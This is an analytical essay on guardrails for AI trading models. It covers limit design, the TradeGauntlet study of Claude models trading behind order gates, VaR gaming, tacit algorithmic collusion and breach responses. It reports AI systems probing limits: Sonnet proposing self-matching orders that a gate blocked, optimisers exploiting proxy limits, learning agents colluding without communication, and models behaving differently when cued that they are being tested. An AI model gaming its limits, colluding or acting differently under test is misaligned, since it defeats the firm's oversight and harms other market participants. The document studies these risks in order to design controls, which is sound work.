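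Haldane and Madouros also varied the amount of data, which tests the premise more directly. They fitted models to random samples of the small US banks and predicted failures among the others. With samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than any model with one indicator, and worse than assigning every bank the same average risk. With 1,000 banks, it did better than the average but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. A model with more parameters can more easily fit chance patterns in a small sample. In *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, the speech's discussant, De Gregorio (2012), found the evidence persuasive.

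Aikman and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, published a fuller version of the large-bank analysis, so the two works are not independent evidence. They used 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. For these they built a decision tree of four questions:

- Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
- If not, is its stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
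- If not, does it have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, meaning money borrowed from institutions and markets and not from ordinary savers? If so, clear it.
- If not, are its retail loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, flag it, and otherwise clear it.

| Method | Failed banks flagged | Surviving banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Tree with four questions | 82% | 50% |
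| Tree without the wholesale funding question | 87% | 63% |

The four-question tree flags half of the banks that survived, which is a poor error rate for anything that blocks automatically. It also isn't clearly better than the leverage ratio alone, since it catches another 8% of the failures but wrongly flags another 15% of the survivors. The tree is better only if a supervisor gives the share of failures caught nearly twice as much weight as the share of survivors wrongly flagged.

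The tree flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%, and did not use the bank's healthy-looking figures on two of the other measures. UBS later needed a rescue. A regression would have weighed the healthier figures against the leverage ratio and might have given a weaker warning. The American bank Wachovia passed both capital questions. The third question did not clear it, but the fourth did, with loans at 1.21 times deposits. Wachovia then failed, partly because of its subprime mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

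All the figures in the table come from the same banks that were used to set the thresholds, which makes the methods look better than they are. Aikman and colleagues therefore also fitted trees and logistic regressions to 70% of the banks, tested them on the remaining 30%, and repeated this 1,000 times. With four indicators, the regression beat the trees built by an algorithm but not the tree built by hand. With three, the algorithm's trees tended to beat the regression. Overall, the simple method was about as good as the standard one. The leverage ratio's success also calls for caution, because the risk-based ratio it beat was not very complex. Banks still reported that ratio under older rules with only a few categories of risk.

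Later work at the Bank of England has found more support for complex models. Suss and Treitel's *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* uses confidential returns from UK banks and supervisors' assessments of them from 2006 to 2012. Their *How to see it coming* reports that machine learning gave better warnings than traditional techniques. Joseph's *Machine learning for financial crisis prediction* (2019) reports that learned models also beat a logistic regression at predicting financial crises outside their training data, which is a different target from the failure of a single bank. Still, these results make it hard to claim that simple models predict better in general. Simple models predict better when data are scarce enough, but nobody can say in advance exactly how scarce that is.

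Checking orders is a different task from that of the bank studies, which try to predict what will happen to an institution over several years. The size rule only checks whether an order is for more than 5,000 shares, which requires no prediction. Data on ordinary orders are also plentiful, since a program that sends 20 orders a second could send 468,000 in one session. But both tasks have few disasters to learn from. The bank evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust a complex classifier fitted to a handful of trading failures, but it does not show that four rules are better than ten.

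Another experiment by Aikman and colleagues is closer to a guardrail. They simulated models of the kind that banks use to decide how much capital to hold against loans. After several calm years, such a model estimates a low risk of default, and the bank ends up with too little capital when losses arrive. The researchers then added a simple rule that the estimated risk could never fall below half its historical average, and otherwise left the model's estimates unchanged. With the rule, losses exceeded capital only on the riskiest category of loans, where the rule cut the number and size of the shortfalls by about a third. For the safer categories, the bank also generally needed less capital than under fixed standard weights.

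### Asymmetric understanding

Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, makes a different argument for simple rules in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), written for the Jackson Hole symposium in August. In most economic models, people know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. A lender may not know whether a borrower is honest, but knows what honesty would mean. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents and people may not share terms in this way. The agents can learn how people think from what people have written, but people cannot translate the agents' decision rules into human concepts. He calls this asymmetric understanding.

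He starts from a definition of understanding. Someone holds a picture *M* of how something works and uses it to answer a question. The picture counts as understanding, for that question, if no correct addition of detail would change the answer by more than a tolerance ε:

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε, for every correct refinement M′ and every intervention i,

where a(M, i) is the answer that *M* gives when somebody makes the change *i*. Aspirin is his example. It went on sale in 1899, and scientists explained how it works only in 1971, but the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. By this definition they had understood what they needed to. This was possible because aspirin has stable effects and does not adapt to the doctor. A trading agent may well adapt to its supervisor. Understanding is asymmetric when one side can answer questions about how the other will respond, while the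 other side's best picture of the first is systematically wrong.

Brunnermeier therefore concludes that the balance between efficiency and simplicity shifts towards simplicity. The supervisor doesn't know the trading strategies well enough to fine-tune rules for them, and every extra condition gives a cleverer counterparty more to exploit. Having the supervisor's own AI write complicated rules does not solve the problem, because the public could not read them. Leaving decisions to officials does not work well either, because AI agents would learn the officials' habits unless the officials decided truly at random. The remaining option is strict, blunt rules, which he admits penalise good and bad risks alike and describes as a retreat.

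Brunnermeier calls the policy part of the paper speculative and the scenario an extreme one to prepare for, and he thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. The case for blunt rules also mainly concerns central banks, which face traders they do not control. A firm is in a much better position with its own model, because it trained the model, can run it on thousands of recorded days and can stop using it.

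The definition is still useful for trading guardrails. With the volume rule in place, the model can offer at most 10% of recent volume in the next five minutes, and no discovery about the network's weights would change that limit. The firm therefore understands its model for the purpose of answering how many shares it can offer, even if nobody can say what it will be selling at 11 a.m. But someone still had to decide to limit the pace of selling. Keeping the rules blunt does not help with that decision, and a firm that does not understand a strategy may not know what to limit.

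### What simple rules block and what they miss

The most common objection to simple rules is that they ignore context. Suppose the model has 500,000 shares to sell, and a large buyer bids $40.00 for 50,000 shares. The bid lasts one minute, and the volume rule lets the model sell only about 12,800 shares in that time. If the model later sells the other 37,200 for three cents less, the rule has cost the firm $1,116. An exception for large bids would avoid this cost, but it would need its own conditions, such as how long the bid has stood and how far it is from the last trade. A few such exceptions would make the list of rules long.

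A more serious weakness is that the rules can miss harm spread over many orders. The volume rule limits how much the model can trade in any five minutes, but lets it keep selling at the same pace all day, even if its selling is driving the price down. The price rule doesn't prevent this, because the band moves down with the midpoint. The stock could fall by 10% in an afternoon without any order breaking one of the four rules.

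### TradeGauntlet

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what such rules prevent and what they cost. The four independent researchers built a simulated exchange for one asset and let two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade on it. Each session lasted 720 seconds. Every 60 seconds the model received the order book, its open orders, its completed trades and the reason any order was rejected, and replied with new orders.

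In each session the model had a legitimate task, either to buy 40 lots cheaply (a lot is the simulator's unit of size) or to act as a market maker without ever being more than 30 lots long or short. In half the sessions the prompt also contained a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The simulated markets included falls in liquidity, trend reversals and sudden price jumps. There were 1,680 sessions in total, 1,440 with Haiku and 240 with Sonnet.

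The researchers compared three conditions:

- No gate, apart from a bound on the position that applied in every session.
- A per-order gate. It rejected an order that was more than twice the usual quantity at the best prices, one that would add a third price level on the same side of the book, and one that would trade against the model's own waiting order.
- An aggregate gate, which added a cap on all the model's waiting orders on one side together. The cap was also twice the usual quantity at the best prices. Sonnet traded only with this gate or with none.

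Surveillance rules then checked each session for three patterns that resemble spoofing, and for self-matches, in which the account is both buyer and seller. Neither model set off an alert while buying. In market making, every alert was for a self-match, caused by a new order trading against the model's own earlier quote. The last column of the table gives the average number of lots bought or sold, whichever was smaller, because a market maker aims to both buy and sell.

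| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 13.1 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, reminder | Per-order | 0 of 120 | 10.4 |
| Haiku, reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
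| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The record of zero self-matches is less impressive than it looks, because the gate rejects every order that would meet the account's own quote, whatever the model does. Sonnet still proposed such orders, and the gate rejected 16 of them. The rule prevented self-matches without teaching the model to trade differently.

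Nandi and colleagues prove the same point for one of the spoofing patterns. Suppose the gate caps the account's waiting orders on one side at *m* times the usual quantity at the best prices, and surveillance raises an alert at *k* times that quantity. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the alert never occurs. When the last order of a group enters the book, the total is at most *m* times the usual quantity, and after that it can only shrink as orders fill or are cancelled. In the study, *m* was 2 and *k* was 3. The proof takes a few lines because both rules are short, which supports the premise that engineers can check them. The result also means that a firm with such a gate cannot cite the absence of these alerts as evidence that its model behaves well.

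The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots a session, or about 15%, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 4.3 lots. In the logs, 63 of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders broke the rule on price levels, because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices at once. Another 16 were the self-matches, and only 9 exceeded the new cap on waiting orders. With a reason attached to each rejection, a firm trying to recover the lost fills would look at the price-level rule first. Without the reasons, it might loosen the cap, which caused little of the loss.

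The reminder cut the share of Sonnet's sessions with an alert by 11 percentage points, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku had hardly any self-matches to prevent, and with the reminder it lost 2.8 lots a session, about a fifth of its fills, with no detectable benefit. Part of that loss may be an artefact, because the analysis excluded sessions in which the model sent a reply that the program could not read. This removed 45 of Haiku's 360 market-making sessions with the reminder but only 4 of the 360 without it. A sentence in a prompt can therefore reduce breaches, but the loss of fills is unpredictable, and Sonnet still traded with itself in 2 of 30 sessions.

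These results come from two models made by one company, with one wording of each prompt and simulated prices. The 15% cost is for a market maker and may be quite different for a program that only sells. In the buying task, the aggregate cap lowered Haiku's order completion by 5 percentage points, but the interval ran from 0.5 to 10 points.

The same study also ran hand-written trading programs under the gates, using two quantity caps that were equally simple and easy to check but had very different effects. With the cap at twice the usual quantity, two programs that worked through a large order lost almost nothing. A patient market maker lost 31% of its volume, although its profit did not detectably change. With the cap at one times the usual quantity, one of the two order-working programs completed about 20 percentage points less of its order, and two of the three market makers could hardly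 trade.

### Rules that block and detectors that alert

Nandi and colleagues also trained a learned detector, a logistic regression that uses seven measurements of the orders in a session. They trained it on 600 sessions of randomly generated manipulative trading and 50 sessions of legitimate trading. In a test on new sessions of both kinds, it flagged all 100 manipulative sessions, while the written surveillance rules flagged 64. It also flagged the order patterns that automated searches found and the written rules missed. The test patterns belonged to the same family as the training patterns, which makes the perfect score less surprising.

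The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker that replaced its quotes often. It flagged none of the 400 sessions of the other legitimate programs, so every false alarm fell on one trader, even though the false-alarm rate over all 500 sessions was only 3%. Adding a second detector, based on the ratio of orders to trades, raised that trader's number of flagged sessions to 23 without catching any more manipulation. The written rules flagged no legitimate sessions.

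Given these numbers, it seems better to let written rules block orders and have the learned detector only raise alerts. If the detector could block orders, it would interrupt an honest market maker in about one session in seven, and other traders depend on that market maker for prices. A false alert only takes time to review, though that time adds up when real manipulation is rare. A written rule can safely block an order when the forbidden action is exactly defined and nearly always a mistake, such as trading against the account's own quote or selling more shares than the firm has left. The learned detector is better suited to patterns that no single threshold describes.

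The drawback of this division is that an alert comes after the orders. While a person reads it, only the simple rules limit the damage, so the firm has to set them at a level where it can afford the losses. If somebody takes five minutes to respond during the $20 million sale, a faulty model can sell as much as the volume cap allows in that time. The firm could also let an alert tighten the rules automatically, say by lowering the volume cap from 10% to 5%. A false alarm would then slow the sale without stopping it.

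The detector should also receive the orders that the rules reject. In the sessions where Sonnet traded behind the gate, surveillance of completed trades would have found nothing wrong. Only the 16 rejected orders showed that the model was still trying to trade with itself.

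## How an optimiser behaves against a fixed limit

Rules affect the orders that pass as well as the ones they visibly reject, such as Sonnet's. Training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring permitted action, which is often exactly at the limit.

### Trading at the cap

Suppose the price is drifting down, so the model in the $20 million sale gains by selling early, although selling fast also pushes the price down. Let *x* be its share of market volume in per cent, and let its score, in thousands of dollars, be

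f(x) = 28x − x².

The numbers are invented. Without a limit, the best pace is 14% of volume. The volume rule permits only 10%, and because the score rises all the way to 14%, the best permitted pace is exactly 10%. Economists call the slope of the score at that point the shadow price of the limit:

λ = f′(10) = 28 − 20 = 8.

Raising the cap by a tenth of a percentage point would therefore add about $800 to the score. If the best pace were 7%, the cap would make no difference and λ would be zero.

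This matters when a firm chooses its caps. Suppose it settled on 10% after studying a year in which its human traders averaged 5% and reached 10% on a few hectic days, without visible damage to the price. Those records are decent evidence that the market can absorb 10% occasionally, but poor evidence that it can absorb selling at 10% all day, which the cap may now produce.

When the shadow price is high, the model can also raise its score a lot through trades that don't raise the measured quantity. The volume rule leaves little room for such trades because it counts every share, but risk measures leave much more.

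### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Hall cites Goodhart's law in his speech, along with the related Lucas critique, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to a system when they know how it rewards and punishes them. Brunnermeier gives the more familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

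A limit usually caps a proxy for the risk of large losses. The firm uses that measure because high readings tended to go with large losses among the trades its people used to make. That relationship depended on how those people chose their trades, and an optimiser chooses differently. It searches all the permitted trades for the highest score, and if risky trades tend to pay more, it favours those whose risk the measure understates. This can happen even if the model has no information about the limit, because the limit permits such trades and the training rewards them.

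Goodhart's law applies less when the firm directly limits what it cares about. The rule "never sell more than remains" works equally well however capable the model is, because overselling is itself the harm the firm wants to prevent.

### A position that passes a value-at-risk limit

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a position has a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. If a desk's 99% one-day VaR is $1 million, the desk loses more than that on 1% of days. Suppose a firm limits the desk's VaR to $1 million.

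For an ordinary position, whose daily results follow a bell curve around zero, VaR is also a fair guide to losses on the worst days. When VaR is $1 million, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, called expected shortfall, is about $1.15 million.

Now take a position that earns $300,000 with probability 99.2% and loses $30 million with probability 0.8%. Selling insurance against a market crash has roughly this shape. The expected gain is

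0.992 × $300,000 − 0.008 × $30,000,000 = $57,600 a day.

A loss occurs on fewer than 1% of days, so the 99% VaR shows no loss at all and the position passes. The worst 1% of days consists of the 0.8% with the large loss and another 0.2% with the usual gain, so the expected shortfall is

(0.008 × $30,000,000 − 0.002 × $300,000) / 0.01 = $23.94 million.

The limit doesn't restrict the size of this position. At ten times the size, it would lose $300 million on a bad day, and the VaR would still show no loss. A model that maximises expected profit under this limit alone would keep adding to the position.

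Past results may not reveal the problem either. A 60-day trial has about a 62% chance of showing no loss. Over a year of 250 trading days, the desk should expect two losses of $30 million. A risk manager who checks the VaR figure by counting the days when losses exceeded it would expect two or three such days, and so would find nothing wrong.

A limit of $1 million on expected shortfall would cut the position to about 4% of its original size. But expected shortfall is also an average, so a position with a rarer and larger loss can stay within the limit, as the third position in this table does.

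| Position | 99% VaR | Average loss on the worst 1% of days | Average loss on the worst 0.01% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around zero | $1.0 million | $1.15 million | $1.7 million |
| Earns $300,000, or loses $30 million with probability 0.8% | No loss | $23.9 million | $30 million |
| Earns $20,000, or loses $100 million with probability 0.01% | No loss | $0.98 million | $100 million |

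The last column would catch both, but nobody can estimate it from trading records, because one day in 10,000 is one trading day in 40 years. A firm that wants to limit such losses has to imagine the event and work out what the position would lose.

### Basak and Shapiro's theorem

It is easy to design a position that defeats VaR on paper. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sensible investor would move towards such a position even without intending to defeat VaR.

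Their investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed future date and dislikes risk. The VaR limit requires that

P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α,

where *W* is final wealth, *F* is a floor and α is a small probability such as 1%. The investor may end below the floor, but only with probability α. Nothing in the condition restricts how far below.

For example, an investor with $100 million faces three possible market states and can buy claims that each pay $1 in one state only. The investor has logarithmic utility, so without a limit they spend on each state in proportion to its probability, here $80 million, $19 million and $1 million. The floor is $90 million and α is 1%.

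| State | Probability | Price of a $1 claim | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with the VaR limit | Wealth with an expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | $0.7225 | $110.7m | $107.5m | $105.2m |
| Middle | 19% | $0.2375 | $80.0m | $90.0m | $90.0m |
| Worst | 1% | $0.0400 | $25.0m | $24.3m | $65.0m |

To meet the VaR limit, the investor has to raise wealth in the middle state to $90 million, which costs $21.4 million instead of $19 million. That leaves less to spend on the other two states, so the limit lowers wealth in the worst state from $25 million to $24.3 million.

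Basak and Shapiro prove this for a continuous range of states. The investor insures fully against intermediate losses and leaves the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. Protection costs the most per unit of probability in those states. The choice of states doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or taste for risk. When the limit binds, the expected extreme loss is at least as large as it would be without one.

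The limit also changes the investor's behaviour before the end of the period. If the market falls and the investor is close to missing the floor, it becomes optimal to hold more stock than an unconstrained investor would, because a rise could still bring wealth back to the floor and a further fall doesn't count against the limit. A firm that scores a trading model on finishing the day above some threshold gives it a similar incentive in the last hour.

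As a remedy, they propose limiting the expected loss instead of its probability. The expected loss is measured as the price today of covering any shortfall below the floor. In the last column of the table, that price may be at most $1 million, and the investor keeps $65 million in the worst state. Under such a limit, the investor never holds a larger share in stocks than an unconstrained investor would.

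In the paper's calculations, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger under a VaR limit than with no limit, but they were often two to ten times as large as under the expected-loss limit. So the main problem with VaR in this model is that it protects very little in a catastrophe, while the extra harm it does is modest.

The theorem assumes that the investor can trade continuously and without cost, can buy protection against every possible outcome, and knows all the probabilities. It also assumes that prices never jump. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed for jumps and found that the investor then moves closer to insuring against all losses, which eases the problem. They also found that an investor who overlooks or underestimates the risk of jumps fails to meet the VaR limit.

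The problem is worse with a learned optimiser because, unlike this investor, it has only its training data and not the true probabilities. If the simulated market contained no crash, selling crash insurance would have looked like a steady source of income. Hall notes that Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, calculated its VaR from data that did not go back to volatile periods such as 1987. Basak and Shapiro suggest that the large losses of 1998 could instead have resulted from a rational response to VaR limits. Both explanations could be true, and a firm that gives a model a short history and a VaR limit risks both problems.

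### Collusion that no single firm's orders reveal

In these examples, the harm falls mainly on the firm that set the limit. Learning traders can also harm everyone else in the market while each stays well within its own limits. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

In each period of the simulation, traders buy or sell a new asset whose true value is random. Two or more speculators know the value. They trade alongside a noise trader, who buys or sells at random, and investors who ignore news about the value and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the pricing error. A speculator who buys *x* units at price *p* earns (*v* − *p*)*x*, where *v* is the true value. The more the speculators buy, the closer the price moves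 to the value and the less they earn per unit.

Two benchmarks bracket the outcome. If the speculators compete, each maximises its own profit and ignores the others. If they form a perfect cartel, they trade less on what they know, and their joint profit is higher. The researchers then let learning algorithms take the speculators' places. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimated values *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*, and after each trade it updates one entry:

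Q(s, a) ← (1 − w) Q(s, a) + w [profit + ρ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here *w* is the weight on new experience, ρ is the weight on the future, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state, *s*′. The state consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks at random, less often as training goes on. The algorithms cannot communicate and do not know whom they are trading against.

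They nevertheless earned more than traders who were competing would, across a wide range of markets. Prices carried less information and strayed further from true values, and the market became less liquid. Hall, describing an earlier version of the paper, reported that in some settings profits almost matched those of a full cartel.

In markets with little noise and many investors who ignore the news, the cause is a price trigger. Everyone trades cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately. If it moved a lot, somebody probably traded aggressively, and everyone trades aggressively for a while. Suppose caution earns each speculator 10 a period, a surprise attack earns 15 once, and open competition earns 8. If competition follows for ever, attacking doesn't pay when

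10 / (1 − ρ) ≥ 15 + 8ρ / (1 − ρ), which means ρ ≥ 5/7, or about 0.71.

If the others notice only half of all attacks, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. This is why noise undermines the arrangement.

The algorithms reach this pattern without any such calculation. Early in training, aggressive trading looks best because opponents act at random. Once all the algorithms trade aggressively, aggression becomes less profitable. Occasional random choices then reveal that caution is more profitable after a moderate price move, so the algorithms become cautious in those states, which makes moderate moves more common. After a large move, aggression is still the most profitable choice they have found, and it works as a punishment. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

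In noisier markets, or where few investors ignore the news, the cause is a flaw in learning that the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading earns 40 or loses 18 with equal probability, an average of 11, while cautious trading always earns 10. With *w* = 0.1 and future profits ignored, a single loss lowers the estimate for aggression from the correct 11 to 0.9 × 11 − 1.8 = 8.1. The algorithm now prefers caution and rarely tries aggression again, so the mistake lasts. A gain would raise the estimate to 13.9, but the algorithm would then repeat the trade and correct the error. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, so all the algorithms drift towards caution, and all of them profit from it.

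Fewer speculators mean more collusion in both cases. Less noise strengthens collusion through the price trigger but weakens collusion from the learning flaw, so a regulator could not remove the problem by making the market calmer or noisier. Restricting an algorithm's memory or complexity may likewise deter the first kind but worsen the second, according to a passage from the paper quoted by The Post Millennial.

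No pre-trade check would stop any of this. The harmful behaviour is trading less than a competitor would, and every rule in the guardrail for the $20 million sale sets a maximum. If a competitive order would be for 3,000 shares and a collusive one for 2,000, both pass, and the smaller one looks more prudent. The firm also has little reason to look for the problem, since it shares in the profits. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators have traditionally looked for communication between people, which is absent here.

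### How far the simulations carry over

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a reasonable objection to blaming a trader, but it has less bearing on the harm, because other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning flaw may not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier work.

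A more serious doubt is whether the results would hold in a real market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) points out that the results describe what the algorithms do once learning has stabilised in an endlessly repeated game. The rules and mix of traders in the simulated market never change. A real market may change long before the algorithms settle, and new competitors can enter when profits are high.

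How much algorithms coordinate also depends on their type. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which algorithms of the kind used here coordinated more than large language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. But Foucault's price-setting experiment, which used simpler algorithms and market makers instead of speculators, also produced uncompetitive prices. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one team's design, although both teams used artificial markets.

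Goldstein (2026), in slides for the European Central Bank's annual forum, defends simulation as the practical option because the theory is intractable and data on real AI traders are scarce. He adds that such experiments raise fewer doubts about realism than laboratory experiments with people. That is true only to the extent that firms use similar algorithms, and in early 2026 professional firms did not run learned models as standalone traders. The simulations show that collusion can arise without communication, but they don't estimate how common it is.

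The same slides describe a follow-up study in which algorithms that plan ahead learn to buy together, inflate a price and then sell together. Limits on volume and position would presumably restrain each trader more here, because the strategy requires large trades.

Most remedies for collusion are outside any one firm's control. Brunnermeier suggests replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions held at random times, and publishing less detailed data. These changes make it harder for traders to see who stopped colluding and to retaliate quickly. He also suggests requiring a mix of AI architectures.

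### Training with and without the guardrail

A firm has to decide whether to apply the guardrail during training or only once the model starts trading. The choice affects both what the model learns and what the firm can later find out about it.

Suppose the firm trains the selling model without the volume rule, and the model learns that prices tend to be better near the close, so it usually leaves 300,000 shares for the last hour. The firm then adds the 10% rule. In an average hour the rule allows sales of about 154,000 shares, so about 146,000 remain unsold. Each order complies with the rule, but leaving so many shares for the last hour no longer works. The model also has a large holding and very little time to sell it, a situation that didn't occur in training, and nobody knows how well it will trade from there.

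A model trained with the rule active would run out of time in simulation, be penalised for unsold shares and learn to start selling earlier. This is the main argument for training with the rule active, and the shielding experiments, which were done outside finance, give it some support.

Using the guardrail during training creates a separate problem because it interferes with the training data. Suppose the model proposes an order for 8,000 shares and the guardrail cuts it to 5,000. The training program can record this in several ways, and the model learns something different from each.

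- It can record the proposal, 8,000, together with the result of selling 5,000. The update rule then puts the result in the wrong entry of the table. The model learns that an order for 8,000 moves the price no more than an order for 5,000, and if the firm later raises the cap to 10,000, the model will act on that belief.
- It can record the order that the guardrail sent. The entry for 5,000 is now correct, but the entry for 8,000 never changes. If it started out too high, the model will go on proposing 8,000 shares indefinitely, and the guardrail will in effect be choosing the order size. With a guardrail that blocks the order instead of cutting it, the sale would stop.
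- It can record the proposal and add a penalty for the breach. The model then learns to stay inside the limit, at least in the situations it has practised.
- It can remove forbidden orders from the menu before the model chooses. No false data arise, but the firm never learns what the model would have proposed.

Rejected orders like Sonnet's are useful evidence because they show what a model still attempts under the limit. Training a model to avoid breaches, or making breaches impossible to propose, removes this evidence without necessarily changing the strategy that produced it. If the rule were removed, a model that never proposes more than 10% of volume might stay at 10% or go to 40%, and its log from under the rule would look the same in both cases.

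A firm can get most of the benefit of both approaches by training with the rule and then switching it off in simulation. A rise in the model's pace from 10% to 11% would show that the rule restrains the model only slightly, while a rise to 40% would show how much depends on the rule working. The firm can also train the model with a cap of 8% and enforce 10% in the live market. Any live proposal above 8% then shows that the model is behaving differently than it did in training, and the firm learns this before the hard limit applies.

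The firm has to keep the separate pre-trade check however it trains the model, because retraining can overwrite what the model has learned about a limit.

### Measures that are harder to satisfy by luck or search

One response is to limit outcomes as well as orders. In the $20 million sale, an outcome rule could halve the volume cap whenever the stock has fallen 3% further than similar stocks since the sale began. The rule would sometimes slow the sale when the fall had another cause, and it acts only after some damage. But it doesn't require anyone to foresee how the model would cause the fall.

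Another approach is to use several measures that fail in different ways. Adding a 97.5% VaR limit to a 99% one would not catch the $30 million position, which shows no loss on either. A 99.5% VaR limit would catch it, but not a similar position that loses $30 million with probability 0.4%. A limit on the loss in a specified crash is more useful, because the features that keep a position's VaR low do not reduce its loss in the crash. Two or three very different limits are probably better than ten similar ones, which would also be harder to test.

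Firms also need to revise limits, especially after retraining a model. If the cap is 10% of volume, a firm can track the share of five-minute periods in which the model trades at more than, say, 9.5%. If that share is 3%, the cap is a safeguard for unusual moments, but if it is 70%, the cap is usually setting the pace of trading, and the firm should ask whether it would have chosen 10% as its normal pace. Requests to change a limit will tend to be requests to loosen it, because the desk can calculate what the limit costs from the shadow price but has no record of the losses it prevented.

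The most informative check is to test how the model reacts. Hall argues that stress tests should map a trading algorithm's reaction function, meaning what it does in each situation, and look for any tendency to amplify a shock, as well as establish whether the algorithm survives one. For the $20 million sale, the firm could replay the market at 11:00 with the price down by 1%, 2% and so on up to 5%. A model that sells at 4% of volume after every fall behaves very differently from one that jumps to the cap after a fall of 2%, even if neither ever breaches a rule.

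The firm could run several copies of the model in one simulated market, add a trader that competes aggressively, and see whether the copies respond as the price-trigger pattern predicts. Hall wants such testing to continue after launch, partly because other traders' algorithms can change how a model behaves.

According to Brunnermeier, a system trained to maximise returns for their risk during decades of falling interest rates may learn simply to hold long-term bonds, which gain when rates fall. This goal and the intended one lead to the same trades in training, but when rates rise, the system keeps holding the bonds and loses money without breaching any position limit. A test that simulates rising rates would reveal this before the firm lost anything. He also cautions that in some deliberately constructed experiments, language models behaved differently when they had cues that they were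 being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how such a model will trade.

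## What happens at a breach before a person can act

Tests and well-chosen limits make breaches rarer, but a firm still has to plan for them. The system's response in the seconds after a breach has to be automatic, so the firm must choose it in advance, without knowing what will have gone wrong.

### Three kinds of breach

Let F(s) again be the set of orders that the rules permit in state *s*, and let L be the set of states in which the firm is willing to leave the account. A breach can then take three forms:

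- Order breach: the model proposes an order *a* that is not in F(s).
- State breach: the account is in a state *s* that is not in L, whether or not the model has proposed anything.
- Monitor failure: the guardrail works from a recorded state ŝ that differs from the true *s*, or it does not run at all.

An order breach is the easiest to handle because the harm has not happened yet. If the guardrail rejects an order to sell at $4.00, the account does not change.

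A state breach can happen without any order. Suppose the firm adds a rule that no more than 300,000 shares may remain at 1 p.m., and 340,000 are still unsold. Rejecting the model's orders would make things worse, because only selling can end the breach. The system has to act, for example by switching the sale from the model to a fixed schedule. A price move can also cause a state breach. A desk with a $10 million position limit can hold 245,000 shares at $40, but breaches the limit when the price reaches $41. The desk has just gained $245,000, so the system can probably leave this breach for a person to handle.

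If the monitor fails, the guardrail may keep allowing every order while the account is far outside its limits. The response must not rely on data that may be wrong. If the firm's record shows 100,000 shares left when the model has already sold them all, a program that tries to close the position will open a $4 million short position. It is safer to stop sending orders and compare the firm's record with the broker's.

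Monitor failures are hard to notice because nothing visibly happens. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent, built on language models, that traded simulated money at live prices. Its operator found two faults by hand. In the first, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for several days, which excluded them from monitoring, so none of their stop-losses was active. Every page of the interface still displayed the strategies as normal. In the second, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number, and the program recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never existed.

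Regulated firms have similar problems. In March 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000 over a new order system whose trades never reached the bank's automated surveillance. Clients made trades with an underlying value of about $3.05 billion before the bank noticed. In November the FCA warned wholesale banks about failures that had led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

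### From a rejected order to the kill switch

A firm can arrange its automatic responses in order of severity. Each one leaves something exposed.

| Response | What remains exposed |
|---|---|
| Reject one order | The open orders, the shares held and whatever the model proposes 50 milliseconds later |
| Slow the algorithm | The same, with the fault continuing at a lower rate |
| Cancel its open orders | The shares held, and any order that fills before its cancellation arrives |
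| Switch to a fallback | The shares held, which a simple program now sells without regard to news |
| Close the position | The price the firm gets, and any other position that this one was hedging |
| Pull the kill switch | Everything the firm holds, including half-finished hedges |

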